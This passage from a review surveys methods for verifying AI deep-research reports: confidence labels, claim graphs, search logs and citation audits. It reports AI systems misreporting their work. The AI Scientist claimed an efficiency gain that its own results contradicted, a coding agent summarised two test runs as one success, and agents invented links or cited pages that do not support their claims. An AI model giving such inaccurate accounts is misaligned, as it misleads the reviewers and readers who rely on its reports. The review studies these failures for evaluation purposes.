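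Numbers avoid this problem, but readers may not know what the number measures. Some interviewees took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the response was right, others the share of it that was right, and others how much of it came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings within one conversation. For the street-lamp claim, the chance that the Ashdale survey reports no increase on village roads could be 99 per cent, while the chance that dimming is safe on all roads is far lower.

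A fixed scale with published definitions could reduce both kinds of confusion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. It rates confidence on a separate scale, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. These definitions would help only readers who knew them, so a report would need to show the number beside the word. The scale would not correct a model that called a claim "very likely" when its true chance was 60 per cent.

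GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, may suit research reports better because its ratings come with reasons. It has four levels of certainty, from high to very low. Reviewers lower the rating for specific problems, such as studies that disagree or that cover different conditions from those in the claim. A GRADE-style label on the street-lamp claim could read "Low: the only study covers village roads". The reader could check that reason against the survey, which is impossible with a bare "60%". None of these experiments tested a GRADE or IPCC scale.

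## Claim graphs: proposals, prototypes and first trials

A reader of the street-lamp report could learn from a GRADE-style label that the only study covers village roads, but not which other statements depend on that study. A claim graph records those connections. Researchers have published several designs and prototypes, but few have timed people using them.

### Building a graph from one paragraph

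Suppose the report contains this paragraph:

> Dimming street lamps after midnight cuts electricity use and does not increase road collisions. The ring road is nearly empty at that hour, so the council can safely dim the lamps there and save money.

The agent first splits the paragraph into its five claims, then attaches the evidence for each. In this example, the evidence is two pages of the Ashdale survey and the town's traffic count.

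Next, the agent lists the argument's assumptions. The survey covers only village roads, so the collision claim assumes that the same pattern holds on other roads. The claim about money assumes that the council's bill depends on how much electricity the lamps use, which would be false if the council paid a flat fee per lamp. Finally, the agent links the pieces and gives each link a type, which in this example is always "supports".

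| Statement | Type | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Dimming does not increase collisions | Claim | Ashdale survey, page 41; the assumption about other roads |
| Dimming cuts electricity use | Claim | Ashdale survey, page 63 |
| The ring road is nearly empty after midnight | Claim | Traffic count |
| The council can safely dim the ring road | Claim | The collision claim and the traffic claim together |
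| Dimming the ring road saves money | Claim | The electricity claim; the assumption about the bill |
| Other roads behave like village roads | Assumption | Nothing |
| The bill depends on electricity used | Assumption | Nothing |

If the agent later found the neighbouring county's study of main roads, it would add the study with a "contradicts" link to the collision claim.

A reviewer who cares only about safety can start at the ring-road claim and work backwards. That claim depends on the collision and traffic claims, which in turn depend on page 41, the traffic count and the assumption about other roads. On page 41 the reviewer sees that the engineers studied villages, which is a reason to question the assumption. The reviewer can ignore three of the graph's eight links, which concern electricity and money.

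Software can also follow the links forwards from a failed source to the claims that depend on it. If the county withdraws the whole survey, every claim except the traffic claim loses support. If only the collision counts were faulty, the collision and ring-road claims lose support and the other three keep theirs. A reader of ordinary prose would have to reread the report to find these effects. But the software can find only the dependencies that the agent recorded.

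### Four measures of a graph

In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed a standard for graphs of this kind, called Auditable Autonomous Research. Their graphs contain sources, reasoning steps and the report's final claims. Each source comes with an excerpt and the time of retrieval. Links can be labeled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite", and each "supports" link carries a number from 0 to 1 for its strength.

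In their definition, no link can lead out of a final claim, so a reviewer who found a fault in the collision claim would have no link to follow from it to the ring-road claim. To record that dependency, the agent would have to put the argument the two claims share in a reasoning step that leads to both.

The standard has four measures. In the formulas, vertical bars mean "the number of" and Σ means "add up".

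*Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to sources. C is the set of claims, and π(c) is everything in the graph that leads to claim c.

> PCov = |{c in C : π(c) is complete}| ÷ |C|

*Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. P is the set of pairs in which claim c cites source s, and v(c, s) is how strongly s supports c. The metric is the fraction of pairs in P for which v(c, s) is above a chosen threshold τ.

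> PSnd = (1 ÷ |P|) × Σ 1[v(c, s) > τ]

*Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports. It equals |D|/|K|, where K is the set of conflicting pairs of sources and D is the set of those pairs it reports.

> CTran = |D| ÷ |K|

*Audit effort* (T) is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim, given the graph and the sources.

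> AEff = (1 ÷ |C_sample|) × Σ T_c

The first three formulas have gaps. If the agent forgot to attach the traffic count, the traffic claim would have no source, but the ring-road claim would still have one good branch. Coverage would be 80 per cent if that branch made its path "complete" and 60 per cent if it didn't, and the formula doesn't specify which.

Soundness tests one source at a time. The survey and the traffic count support the ring-road claim only in combination, so if the report cited them both for that claim, each citation would fail even if the reasoning were good. Contradiction transparency covers only the sources that the agent retrieved, so an agent that never opened the study of main roads would not be penalized for leaving it out.

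Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a question about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. They compare two ways of deriving three claims from the same four sources. The one without a graph scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency. The one with a graph scores 1 on all three measures.

This comparison is a constructed example meant to explain the measures, so it isn't evidence that real agents would do better with graphs. It is also unclear how the 0.25 was calculated. In the figure's caption it is described as one valid citation out of four, but in the text as one claim out of four with a complete path, although there are only three claims. The example gives no value for audit effort, the only one of the four measures that records a reviewer's time.

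The standard also requires checking to take much less effort than generating. By generating, Rasheed and colleagues probably mean doing the research by hand, since they make that comparison when they describe the hours that evaluators spent on The AI Scientist. If they meant the agent's own effort, almost no deep research agent could meet the requirement, because the agent writes in minutes and a person may need hours to check the result.

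### Counting steps instead of minutes

Measuring audit effort requires timing experts as they work, so Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating it by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path. They don't report testing this estimate against measured times.

The count seems reasonable within the street-lamp graph, where one item leads to the electricity claim and five lead to the ring-road claim, which would surely take longer to check. The count also fits part of the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, in which the sentences with the most citations took much longer to check than quoted ones.

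A count of steps and sources ignores wording and length, so it would miss two other effects on checking time. In the same experiment, paraphrased sentences took longer to check than quoted ones, despite having almost as few citations. Slobodkin and colleagues also cut checking time by citing short passages instead of whole documents.

The number of items would be a worse guide if developers tried to minimize it. An agent could link the survey directly to the ring-road claim and leave out the traffic count, the intermediate claims and the assumption. The number would fall from five to one, but the reader would have to work out the missing steps. The estimate may help a reviewer plan which claims in one graph to check, but it is a poor way to compare systems.

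### Blueprints

The idea of mapping arguments is much older than AI agents. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin analysed an argument as a claim, the data behind it and a "warrant" that connects the two. In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed an information system organized around issues, positions and arguments. Nanopublications, which date from 2010, package a single scientific statement with a record of its origin so that software can read both.

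Ma thinks such efforts stalled largely because authors did the extra work and got little in return. He revives the idea in his blueprints because he thinks checking is now the scarce resource and AI agents can do much of the structuring.

The closest model for claim graphs is leanblueprint, a tool for mathematicians who translate long proofs into Lean, a language in which software can check each step. The tool divides a proof into small statements and shows which of them Lean has checked. Contributors to one large proof could therefore work on single steps without understanding the whole. Outside mathematics, software can't check steps this way, so people have to judge whether each one holds.

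A blueprint has seven types of node:

- Claims, evidence and assumptions carry the argument.
- Definitions fix the meaning of terms, and questions mark what remains open.
- A risk is an objection attached to a particular claim.
- A synthesis explains in prose how several premises support a conclusion jointly.

Each link has one of five types: "supports", "expands", "contradicts", "addresses" or "relates". Each node also has a status. A claim moves from "draft" to "stated" to "supported", and evidence moves from "missing" to "cited" to "verified".

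A reviewer of the street-lamp blueprint might attach a risk to the collision claim, pointing out that the engineers excluded three villages with broken counters. The author could add a node that addresses the risk, or lower the claim's status from "supported" to "stated". The objection would appear beside the claim instead of in a separate review.

In Ma's working prototype, people edit the graph in a web browser while AI agents edit the same file through typed commands, and each side's changes reach the other in about a fifth of a second. About a dozen automatic rules check for structural faults, such as circular support or a claim marked "supported" with nothing supporting it. The rules only trigger warnings, because they can't check content. The link from page 41 to the collision claim would pass whether or not the page supported the claim.

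Ma proposes testing whether blueprints save time by measuring how long they take to write and check, and by comparing the errors reviewers find in a blueprint and in the matching paper. He also discusses several objections. An author can hide the hard part of an argument inside one large node, and a dishonest author can fabricate a blueprint as easily as a paper. Journals might demand blueprints without making reviewers' work easier. Some research, such as ethnography, may not fit the format.

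He replies that a blueprint doesn't prevent fabrication but does let a reviewer challenge a single link or spot a circular argument more easily than prose does. This is plausible for a careful reviewer, but less reassuring for a deep research report, where the agent that wrote the text would probably also write the graph and could repeat the same misreading in both.

### Graphs from working agents

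Calculations may be the easiest material for a claim graph, because software can rerun a calculation more easily than it can judge whether a cited page supports a broad claim. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that links each claim in its report to the computation behind it. In a report on 138,236 card payments, for example, the overall fraud rate of 7.79 per cent is linked to a single average over the data. A reviewer who doubts a figure can inspect that branch of the graph instead of deriving the figure again from the agent's log. The graph also revealed that two slightly different statements described the same hourly peak in fraud, because both led back to overlapping calculations.

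*SciForge* (2026) presents a desktop workbench for scientists and includes a graph for a literature-based project. In one session about finding drug targets, the graph had 32 nodes, four of them claims, and 21 links. It made it easy to inspect a fabricated reference to a protein database, though this was a demonstration, not a trial. Connecting 32 nodes takes at least 31 links, so a graph with only 21 was in at least 11 separate pieces, at least seven of which contained no claim. A reader could not tell from these numbers whether the material in the pieces without claims was irrelevant or the software had missed its connection to a claim.

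*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds graphs from the recorded sessions of a coding agent. Ordinary software copies the record of each command and its output. A language model then groups the records and adds links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". At the end of one session, the agent reported a single successful test run. The graph showed that one run had tested the main function and a later one had tested a repair for missing inputs.

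Kim and colleagues warn that the model's groupings and links can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so their interface keeps the original records accessible. They demonstrated the system on two sessions but did not test it with reviewers.

### FactReview

The most relevant timed study is *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Its system extracts the checkable claims from a research paper and compares them with related literature, the paper's derivations and its code, which the system sometimes runs. It then gives each claim one of four statuses: "Supported", "Flawed", "Questioned" (the authors might be able to explain the problem) or "Unverified". Every entry includes the original passage and the evidence, but the entries aren't linked to show which claims depend on which, as they would be in a claim graph.

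A language model judges the evidence, and a simple program then assigns the status by fixed rules. When the language model assigned the status itself from the same evidence, it labelled 12.4 per cent of flawed or questionable claims "Supported", compared with 6.8 per cent under the fixed rules.

The human study used 36 papers and ten master's or doctoral students who had reviewed papers before. Three students read each paper and listed its claims without help. The researchers then pooled these claims with FactReview's and removed the invalid ones. On average, a student found 68.3 per cent of the remaining claims, and FactReview found 88.1 per cent. Neither figure includes claims that both the students and FactReview missed. The students accepted 72.6 per cent of the extra claims that FactReview extracted and rejected or were unsure about the rest.

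The students and FactReview gave the same status to only 61.5 per cent of the claims that both had found. The students marked 53.6 per cent of their claims "Unverified", but FactReview gave that status to only 31.2 per cent of those. FactReview may have found evidence that the students had no time to look for, or it may have assigned verdicts too readily.

For the timed part, three different students reviewed each paper. One worked alone, one had a report from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one had a report from FactReview.

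| | Alone | With Codex | With FactReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per review | 95.6 | 33.7 | 24.8 |
| Known issues found per paper | 5.6 | 7.1 | 9.4 |

Reviewers with FactReview took 74 per cent less time and found more problems. Because both measures improved, there is no trade-off to calculate under Lijo's rule. But reviewers with Codex's reports saved 62 minutes, compared with 71 for FactReview, so most of the saving came from having an AI report at all. The difference between the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of organizing a report by claims either. Codex received the same checking instructions as FactReview for the automated tests, so its reports may have followed a similar structure, and FactReview's contents were more accurate in those tests.

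The issue count may also favor FactReview. Annotators prepared the list of known issues by starting with claims that FactReview's software had proposed, then removing invalid claims and adding missing ones. Reviewers received no credit for problems outside the list.

The researchers don't report how many wrong criticisms the reviewers copied from the AI reports. FactReview's report covered only 77.2 per cent of the confirmed issues that students raised when working alone, and someone who finishes in 25 minutes may never look for the rest.

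Review time was measured from when the reviewer opened the paper, so it excluded the time the system took to produce its report. Producing the report could take up to an hour of machine time per paper and cost an average of $3.20 in model calls, including 28 cents for extracting the claims. For papers on which the system completed an experiment, the total was $14.40. Structuring a report into claims therefore looks cheap compared with gathering the evidence.

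### Other trials

Few researchers have timed readers with and without a claim graph. The nearest other trial is *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), which tested graphs of a model's step-by-step reasoning, not of research reports. People judged the reasoning correctly 85.6 per cent of the time with an interactive graph and 73.5 per cent with plain text. They located the wrong step 85.2 per cent of the time with the graph and 66.1 per cent with plain text. They were also slightly faster with the graph, taking 57.9 seconds instead of 64.7.

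This is encouraging, because people became more accurate without slowing down. But people using an interactive version of the text without the graph were 80.6 per cent accurate, so more than half of the improvement over plain text may have come from the interactive design. A chain of reasoning is also easier to check than a research report in that much of what the reader needs is on the screen.

*EvidenceLens* (2026), which presents a grid of claims and evidence for financial questions, proposes a study that would separate these effects. Its four groups would see an answer alone, an answer with citations, a list of claims, or the full grid. If the list and grid groups did equally well, the benefit would come from splitting the text into claims and not from showing how they connect. The paper reports no results from this study.

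### Wrong links

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong link in a database of relationships between foods, chemicals and diseases, which software had extracted from scientific papers. The database recorded that pineapple contains ozone, and a second link connected ozone to heart disease. The source sentence for the first link was only about treating pineapple with ozone. A reader who opened the excerpt could find the mistake in seconds, but the link alone gave no reason to open it.

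Lee and colleagues also watched five graduate students check a chatbot's answers against tables of such links, after adding errors to the system. Some students accepted an answer after checking only a few rows. One relied on the table because "that's all we have to believe". Students also treated repeated names as more important, although repetition did not indicate importance. The group was tiny and nobody measured how long checking took, but the behavior resembles the over-reliance on explanations seen in larger experiments.

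In response, the researchers built an interface that shows a summary of the evidence first and reveals the answer only after the reader ticks a box to confirm they have checked it. Six food scientists then used it to trace some errors back to their sources. The researchers did not compare it with the tables in a controlled experiment, so it is unclear whether the tick box makes people check more or whether they start ticking it out of habit.

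The risk of error also grows with each link in a branch. The claim that the council can safely dim the ring road depends on five links. If each link has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. A reviewer who samples one or two links could easily miss a bad one. Checking the whole graph means checking eight links for a paragraph with five claims, so a reader saves time only by choosing branches well.

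### Arguments that resist splitting

Some premises support a conclusion only in combination. Neither the collision claim nor the traffic claim settles whether the ring road is safe, but together they give the council a reason to dim it. Two ordinary "supports" links would wrongly suggest that either claim was enough. Ma gives an example from his own paper, which argues that easier writing has weakened science's filters. That conclusion depends on three premises about how the effort of writing and checking has changed, and none of them supports it alone.

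A synthesis node solves the drawing problem by joining the premises before linking them to the conclusion. But its explanation is prose, so the reviewer has to follow the reasoning much as in an ordinary report. Ma therefore treats heavy use of these nodes as a sign that the author may not have split the argument far enough. When a judgment weighs many conflicting studies, further splitting may be impossible, and the reviewer would still have to do the hardest part of the check by reading prose.

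There may also be several good ways to split the same argument. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) compared graphs of how experts and AI models explained what was wrong with 84 false claims about scientific studies. Of GPT-5's 158 lines of reasoning, 19.0 per cent matched an expert's, but after further checks the researchers accepted 81.6 per cent as valid, including the matches. The true share of valid lines may be lower, because GPT-5 built the graphs and was one of the three models that scored them.

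A claim graph can differ from an expert's without being wrong, so scoring graphs by their similarity to a reference graph would penalize sound alternatives. It would be better to measure how many errors reviewers find with each graph and how long they take.

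## Replayable search logs: reproducibility studies and working systems

Claim graphs, quotations and excerpts show only the evidence the agent chose to use. A replayable search log also shows what the agent searched for and which results it ignored.

### Finding a missing study

Suppose a councillor receives the report on street lamps, which concludes that the council can safely dim the ring road. Every quotation matches its source. The log contains three searches:

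| Query | Results | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| street lamp dimming collisions village roads | 31 | 1, 2, 5 |
| night-time collisions after dimming rural | 18 | 1, 4 |
| street lamp dimming electricity savings | 44 | 1, 3 |

The councillor reads the titles of the results that the agent didn't open. The third result of the first search is "Collisions after dimming on main roads", from the neighbouring county. She opens it and learns that night-time collisions on those roads rose from 40 a year to 52, which she would not have found by checking every citation in the report.

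She also notices that none of the logged queries mentions main roads, so she searches for "main road lighting accidents". This turns up a second study, which appeared in none of the agent's results.

### What a log has to contain

| Entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact queries | See what the agent looked for, and reuse or change the wording |
| Date | Tell which studies the search could have found |
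| Search engine or database | Repeat the search in the same place |
| Ranked results | Look for relevant results that the agent ignored |
| Pages opened | Separate unread sources from misread ones |
| Saved copies | Read a page that has since changed or vanished |
| Reasons for exclusion | Judge whether the agent rejected a source for a good reason |
| Model and settings | Know which system made these choices |

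Much of this list has a precedent in systematic reviewing, in which researchers try to find all the studies on a question by a documented method. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) is a 16-item checklist for reporting such searches. Authors should copy and paste each query exactly as they ran it, and name the platform as well as the database. MEDLINE, a large index of medical research, is available through at least ten platforms, and the platform can affect the results. The search date matters because databases grow; MEDLINE added over 900,000 records in the 2018 fiscal year.

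Web search engines also personalize their results, so the checklist asks authors to state whether they tried to reduce this, such as by using private browsing. Authors who looked only at the first 50 results should say so.

An entry for "pages opened" can mislead if the agent saw only part of a page. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested search agents on a fixed collection of web documents that averaged 5,179 words. To save money, they gave the agents only the first 512 tokens of each search result. For 13.5 per cent of the questions, this cut off the answer in every document that contained it. A log should therefore record the text the model received as well as the page's address.

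Saved copies raise a copyright problem. *PRISMA-S* advises authors to remove abstracts from their files of search results before sharing them publicly, and full web pages presumably need similar care. Someone outside the organization that ran the search might therefore get the log without the saved pages.

### Inspecting, replaying and rerunning

Inspecting a log means reading it. Replaying it means running the agent's software again with the saved pages and responses. Rerunning it means sending the queries to a live search engine and having the model do the work again.

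*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that saves each response from the model or a search tool under a code computed from the request. During replay, the software answers an identical request with the saved response instead of calling the model. In strict mode, the replay stops at the first event that differs from the record. The paper calls a successful strict replay a proof that the run is reproducible. That is true of the software's steps, but if the model misread a source in the original run, the replay will repeat the misreading.

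A rerun can give a different result because pages disappear, the search engine changes its ranking, or the model behaves differently. Fu and Schneider explain in *Engineering the Reproducible Literature Review Section for Scholarly Publications and Grant Applications* that language models choose their words partly at random, and that setting the randomness to zero doesn't remove all of the variation. Providers also keep updating their models, so the same prompt may produce different text a few months later. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) therefore calls running an agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

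An exact replay needs the saved model responses as well as the saved pages, because a model that rereads the pages may write a different report. A replay can return saved responses only to requests the agent originally made, and there is none for the councillor's query about main roads. A rerun is better for finding new evidence and for checking whether the conclusion still holds after a second search.

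Repeating a search without the model usually returns the same results if the documents stay fixed. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an AI agent looked for faults in a collection of Slovak web pages, and the researchers later repeated the 147 database requests in its log. Of these, 144 returned the same rows, though five of those requests returned them in a different order. The other three requests had a row limit, and several rows tied for the last places, so the database could return any of the tied rows. These differences could lead an agent that opens only the first few results to read different pages.

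### How often people's searches can be repeated

The best evidence on whether searches can be repeated comes from medicine. In *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024) randomly selected 100 systematic reviews and tried to repeat all their database searches. They counted a search as reproduced if the number of results was within 10 per cent of the original.

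| Stage | Searches left |
|---|---|
| All searches in the 100 reviews | 453 |
| Had enough detail to attempt | 291 |
| Ran | 274 |
| Ran without an expert filling gaps or fixing errors | 132 |
| Had an original number of results to compare | 88 |
| Came within 10 per cent of that number | 47 |

The researchers thus reproduced 10.4 per cent of the searches, and only one review had all of its searches reproduced. Three searches matched the original number exactly, while six differed from it by more than 1,000 per cent. Most of the failed searches could not be usefully compared with the original. Of the 88 searches that could, 53 per cent came within the limit, so poor record-keeping explains more of the failures than changes in the databases do.

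Studies that judge searches only by their written descriptions give higher figures. *A meta-review of transparency and reproducibility-related reporting practices in published meta-analyses* found that 37 of 99 psychology papers reported every detail needed to repeat the search. In *The case of the disappearing librarians*, 78 per cent of 209 reviews that involved librarians had a reproducible search strategy, and 9 per cent gave no strategy. The samples and criteria differ, but part of the gap probably arises because a search can look complete as written and still fail when someone runs it.

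Rethlefsen and colleagues compared only the number of results, so a search could pass while returning different studies. Nearly all the reviews appeared in 2021, the same year as the checklist, so the figures can't show whether the checklist helps. A repeatable search may still be poor. Of the 16 searches that met every reporting and reproduction criterion, ten contained errors, ranging from typing mistakes to faulty search logic.

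An AI agent should be able to avoid the most common human failure, incomplete search records, because its software can save every query, date and result automatically. Web searches are harder to replay than searches of a medical database. The database often lets a later searcher exclude records added after a certain date, but an ordinary web search engine can't restore last year's ranking.

### Freezing the documents

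Researchers who compare AI agents deal with this by having the agents search a fixed collection. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers a free search service over two archived portions of the web, one with about 87 million English pages from 2022 and one with over 180 million from late 2024. A repeated query returns the same ranking. A separate function takes a web address cited in a report and returns the archived text, so a reviewer can read what the agent read even if the live page is gone. Agents that used the service wrote reports about as good as those they wrote with commercial search.

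With a fixed collection, researchers can also measure what a search missed, if someone has identified the relevant documents beforehand. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, an AI model proposed pages that supported the known answer to each question, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking and completing this evidence. The researchers then added misleading pages on similar topics. The final dataset has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

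With a traditional keyword search, GPT-5 retrieved 61.7 per cent of the relevant documents and answered 55.9 per cent of the questions correctly. With a search tool that matches by meaning, it retrieved 79.0 per cent of the documents and answered 70.1 per cent of the questions correctly. Chen and colleagues could attribute this improvement to the search tool because the model and the documents stayed the same. GPT-5 still missed about a fifth of the relevant documents with the better tool. These scores date from August 2025, and newer agents may miss less.

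The collections in use now vary greatly in size. *CORE* (2026) tests an agent on the same 100,195 documents, on about six million Wikipedia articles, and on a web collection of 553 million documents.

Fixed collections go out of date, so they are better suited to experiments than to informing a council's decision. A collection of pages from 2024 would not include a collision study from 2026. For a real report, the agent could search the live web and save everything it retrieves. A reviewer could then replay the original run, but any new query would go to a search engine that has since changed.

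### Systems that record their own work

NovaFabric, developed by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, is open-source software that records an agent's model calls, tool use and files, and adds a digital signature so that an auditor can detect later changes. A replay stops with an error if it departs from the record. By default, the agent keeps running if the recorder fails, so part of a run may be missing, and an auditor can't detect that from the signature. The paper describes the software and presents no new experiments.

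*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a research agent that may add entries to its records but not remove them. It files each plan before running its experiments, so a reviewer could see whether the agent changed the question after seeing the results. It also saves every request to an outside service, with the response and the cost. A single command recalculates the numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model.

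People may need software to read long logs. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) turns a run into a timeline of queries, results, hypotheses and reviews that other AI agents can audit. In one configuration, these auditors can search the record but can't alter it or fetch web pages. An auditor limited this way could notice the unopened study of main roads, but it couldn't look for a study that the original agent never found.

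Fu and Schneider propose a different kind of record for literature reviews written with AI. Authors would submit a machine-readable list of references and a graph of the argument, and an editor or peer reviewer would regenerate the summaries from them. The wording could change as long as it supported the same argument. To detect cherry-picking, the reviewer would summarize all the literature on the question, or several samples of it, and see whether the conclusion held.

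This is a sensible way to cope with models that never write the same text twice, but the authors choose the references themselves and the record contains no search log. A reviewer checking for missing studies would have to search from scratch, and couldn't tell whether the authors had overlooked a study or left it out on purpose. Fu and Schneider propose the idea in a position paper and have not tested it.

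### Reviewer time and missing reasons

These studies don't show whether a log saves a reviewer time. Rethlefsen and colleagues counted search results, the test beds score agents, and Rasheed and colleagues did not time any reviewers.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question with the better tool, and each returned five results. A reviewer inspecting the roughly 109 titles at five seconds each would need about nine minutes. If one report in ten had ignored an important study, the reviewer would spend about 90 minutes for each such study found, and inspection would be worthwhile if missing one wasted more than 90 minutes. Both the five seconds and the one in ten are guesses, and the estimate leaves out the time to read promising results.

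Rasheed and colleagues object that logs omit an agent's reasons. Their example is The AI Scientist's claim that its new method improved efficiency, when the method used 23 per cent more computation and took 18 per cent longer. The evaluators spent hours rereading the code and tracing the logs but could not recover why the agent had interpreted the results that way. Rerunning the system wouldn't help, because the model might make different choices. Under the proposed standard, a system fails if reviewers have to reconstruct its reasoning from logs.

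This is a good argument against relying on logs alone. But the recorded results were enough to show that the efficiency claim was wrong, though not why. A reader deciding whether to trust a claim may not need to know why it is wrong.

A claim graph can't replace the search log, because without the queries a reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked for contrary evidence and found none or never looked.

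The agent can also record its reasons as it works. The entry for the unopened result might read "Excluded: covers main roads, not villages". That may not be why the model skipped the result, but the councillor can still judge the reason, and she would see at once that it is a bad one for ignoring a study when the question is about a ring road.

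## Audits of deployed systems and how readers use them

In most of the experiments described so far, people checked claims because researchers had asked them to, and the claims often came from a prototype. Audits of real products show how many of their citations are wrong. Usage logs and surveys give some idea of how much people check without being asked.

In an influential early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers that people rated more useful tended to have worse citations. The researchers suggested that engines that copied closely from web pages cited them more accurately but produced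 less fluent and helpful answers. These products have changed a great deal since, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

### Invented links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited web addresses exist. They tried every link in reports from two deep research agents and in answers from eight language models with web search. When a link failed, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy from any date.

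By this measure, each system invented between 3.0 and 13.3 per cent of its links. Gemini's deep research agent had the highest rate and gave about 113 links per report, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 links per report and invented 3.5 per cent of them, or one or two per report. Another 6.6 per cent of its links led to pages that no longer existed.

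Together, the two agents invented 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight search models. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate of invented links than the search models' average. The difference may therefore have more to do with Gemini than with deep research in general.

Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors, but the true rates could be lower. The Wayback Machine doesn't save every page, so a real page that it never saved would count as invented if it later disappeared.

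Invented links are fairly easy to remove. The researchers gave three newer models a program that tests each link and checks the archive, and told them to correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same program but kept proposing links that had already been flagged, and 7.5 per cent of its final links were dead. The program could not determine the status of 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. Most of a sample of these links opened in a real browser.

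### Working links that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 language models in their own deep research agent and checked the citations in three steps. Software tested whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's specific facts.

For the 11 commercial models, 94 to 100 per cent of the links worked and 81 to 96 per cent of the linked pages were on topic. But the pages supported the claims in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini did worst. A reader who clicks a few links and glances at the pages would therefore think these reports much better supported than they are.

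The test was stricter than citation precision, so these scores don't mean that 23 to 61 per cent of the citations were useless. A page seems to have failed unless it supported all the facts in a sentence. The test also checked each source separately, so if a sentence needed two sources, both could fail. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. The researchers calibrated the judging model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they give no error rate for it.

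They also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that the agent could make. This table shows the share of citations whose pages supported the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores fell by an average of 42 percentage points from 2 calls to 150, while nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, because a model that has read more pages has more chances to confuse their contents. The scoring may explain part of the fall, since an agent that has read more can write more sentences that combine several sources, and the test tends to fail those sentences even when they are right. The scores for two calls may also rest on very few citations,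 since 11 out of 14 would give 78.6 per cent.

An agent that searches more is more likely to find studies it would otherwise miss, such as the neighbouring county's study of main roads. But if the effect is real, it may also attach more of its claims to the wrong pages. The reader would then have more citations to check, and more of them would be wrong.

### Audits of commercial products

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) audited four commercial deep research products. Each product wrote investment reports on large American companies. A language model extracted the claims, about 19 to 27 per report, and another compared each claim with the page it cited.

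The cited page did not contain the claim in 11.2 per cent of cases for OpenAI, 17.3 per cent for Gemini, 18.5 per cent for Perplexity and 34.1 per cent for Grok. That is two or three claims in a typical OpenAI report and six or seven in a typical Grok report. Another 3 to 13 per cent of claims were impossible to check because the link was inaccessible, was too general or led to a page that keeps changing. Numerical claims, which investors rely on heavily, were supported less often than descriptive ones. Perplexity's sources supported 73.7 per cent of its numerical claims and 88.7 per cent of the others.

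Quality ratings were a poor guide to how well the citations supported the claims. Gemini's reports got the highest ratings of the four, but a smaller share of their claims were supported by the cited pages than in OpenAI's or Perplexity's reports. OpenAI and Grok tied for the lowest ratings, although OpenAI had the best-supported claims and Grok the worst. GPT-5 rated the reports because a human expert needed tens of hours to grade the quality of just one. In a small trial, its ratings had agreed well with those of human experts.

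The ranking of products also depends on the audit. An earlier benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), measured the same four brands' citation accuracy on more general research questions. The next table compares its results, as Haque and colleagues report them, with their own.

| Product | Accurate citations, general questions | Supported claims, investment reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 86.0% |
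| Gemini | 81.4% | 69.6% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 53.2% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 75.6% |

OpenAI ranked last in the first audit but first in the second. The audits covered different subjects and used different scoring methods, and the companies may have updated their products in between. Someone choosing a research agent could not safely rely on either ranking. All these products have changed since the audits, so current rates may be quite different.

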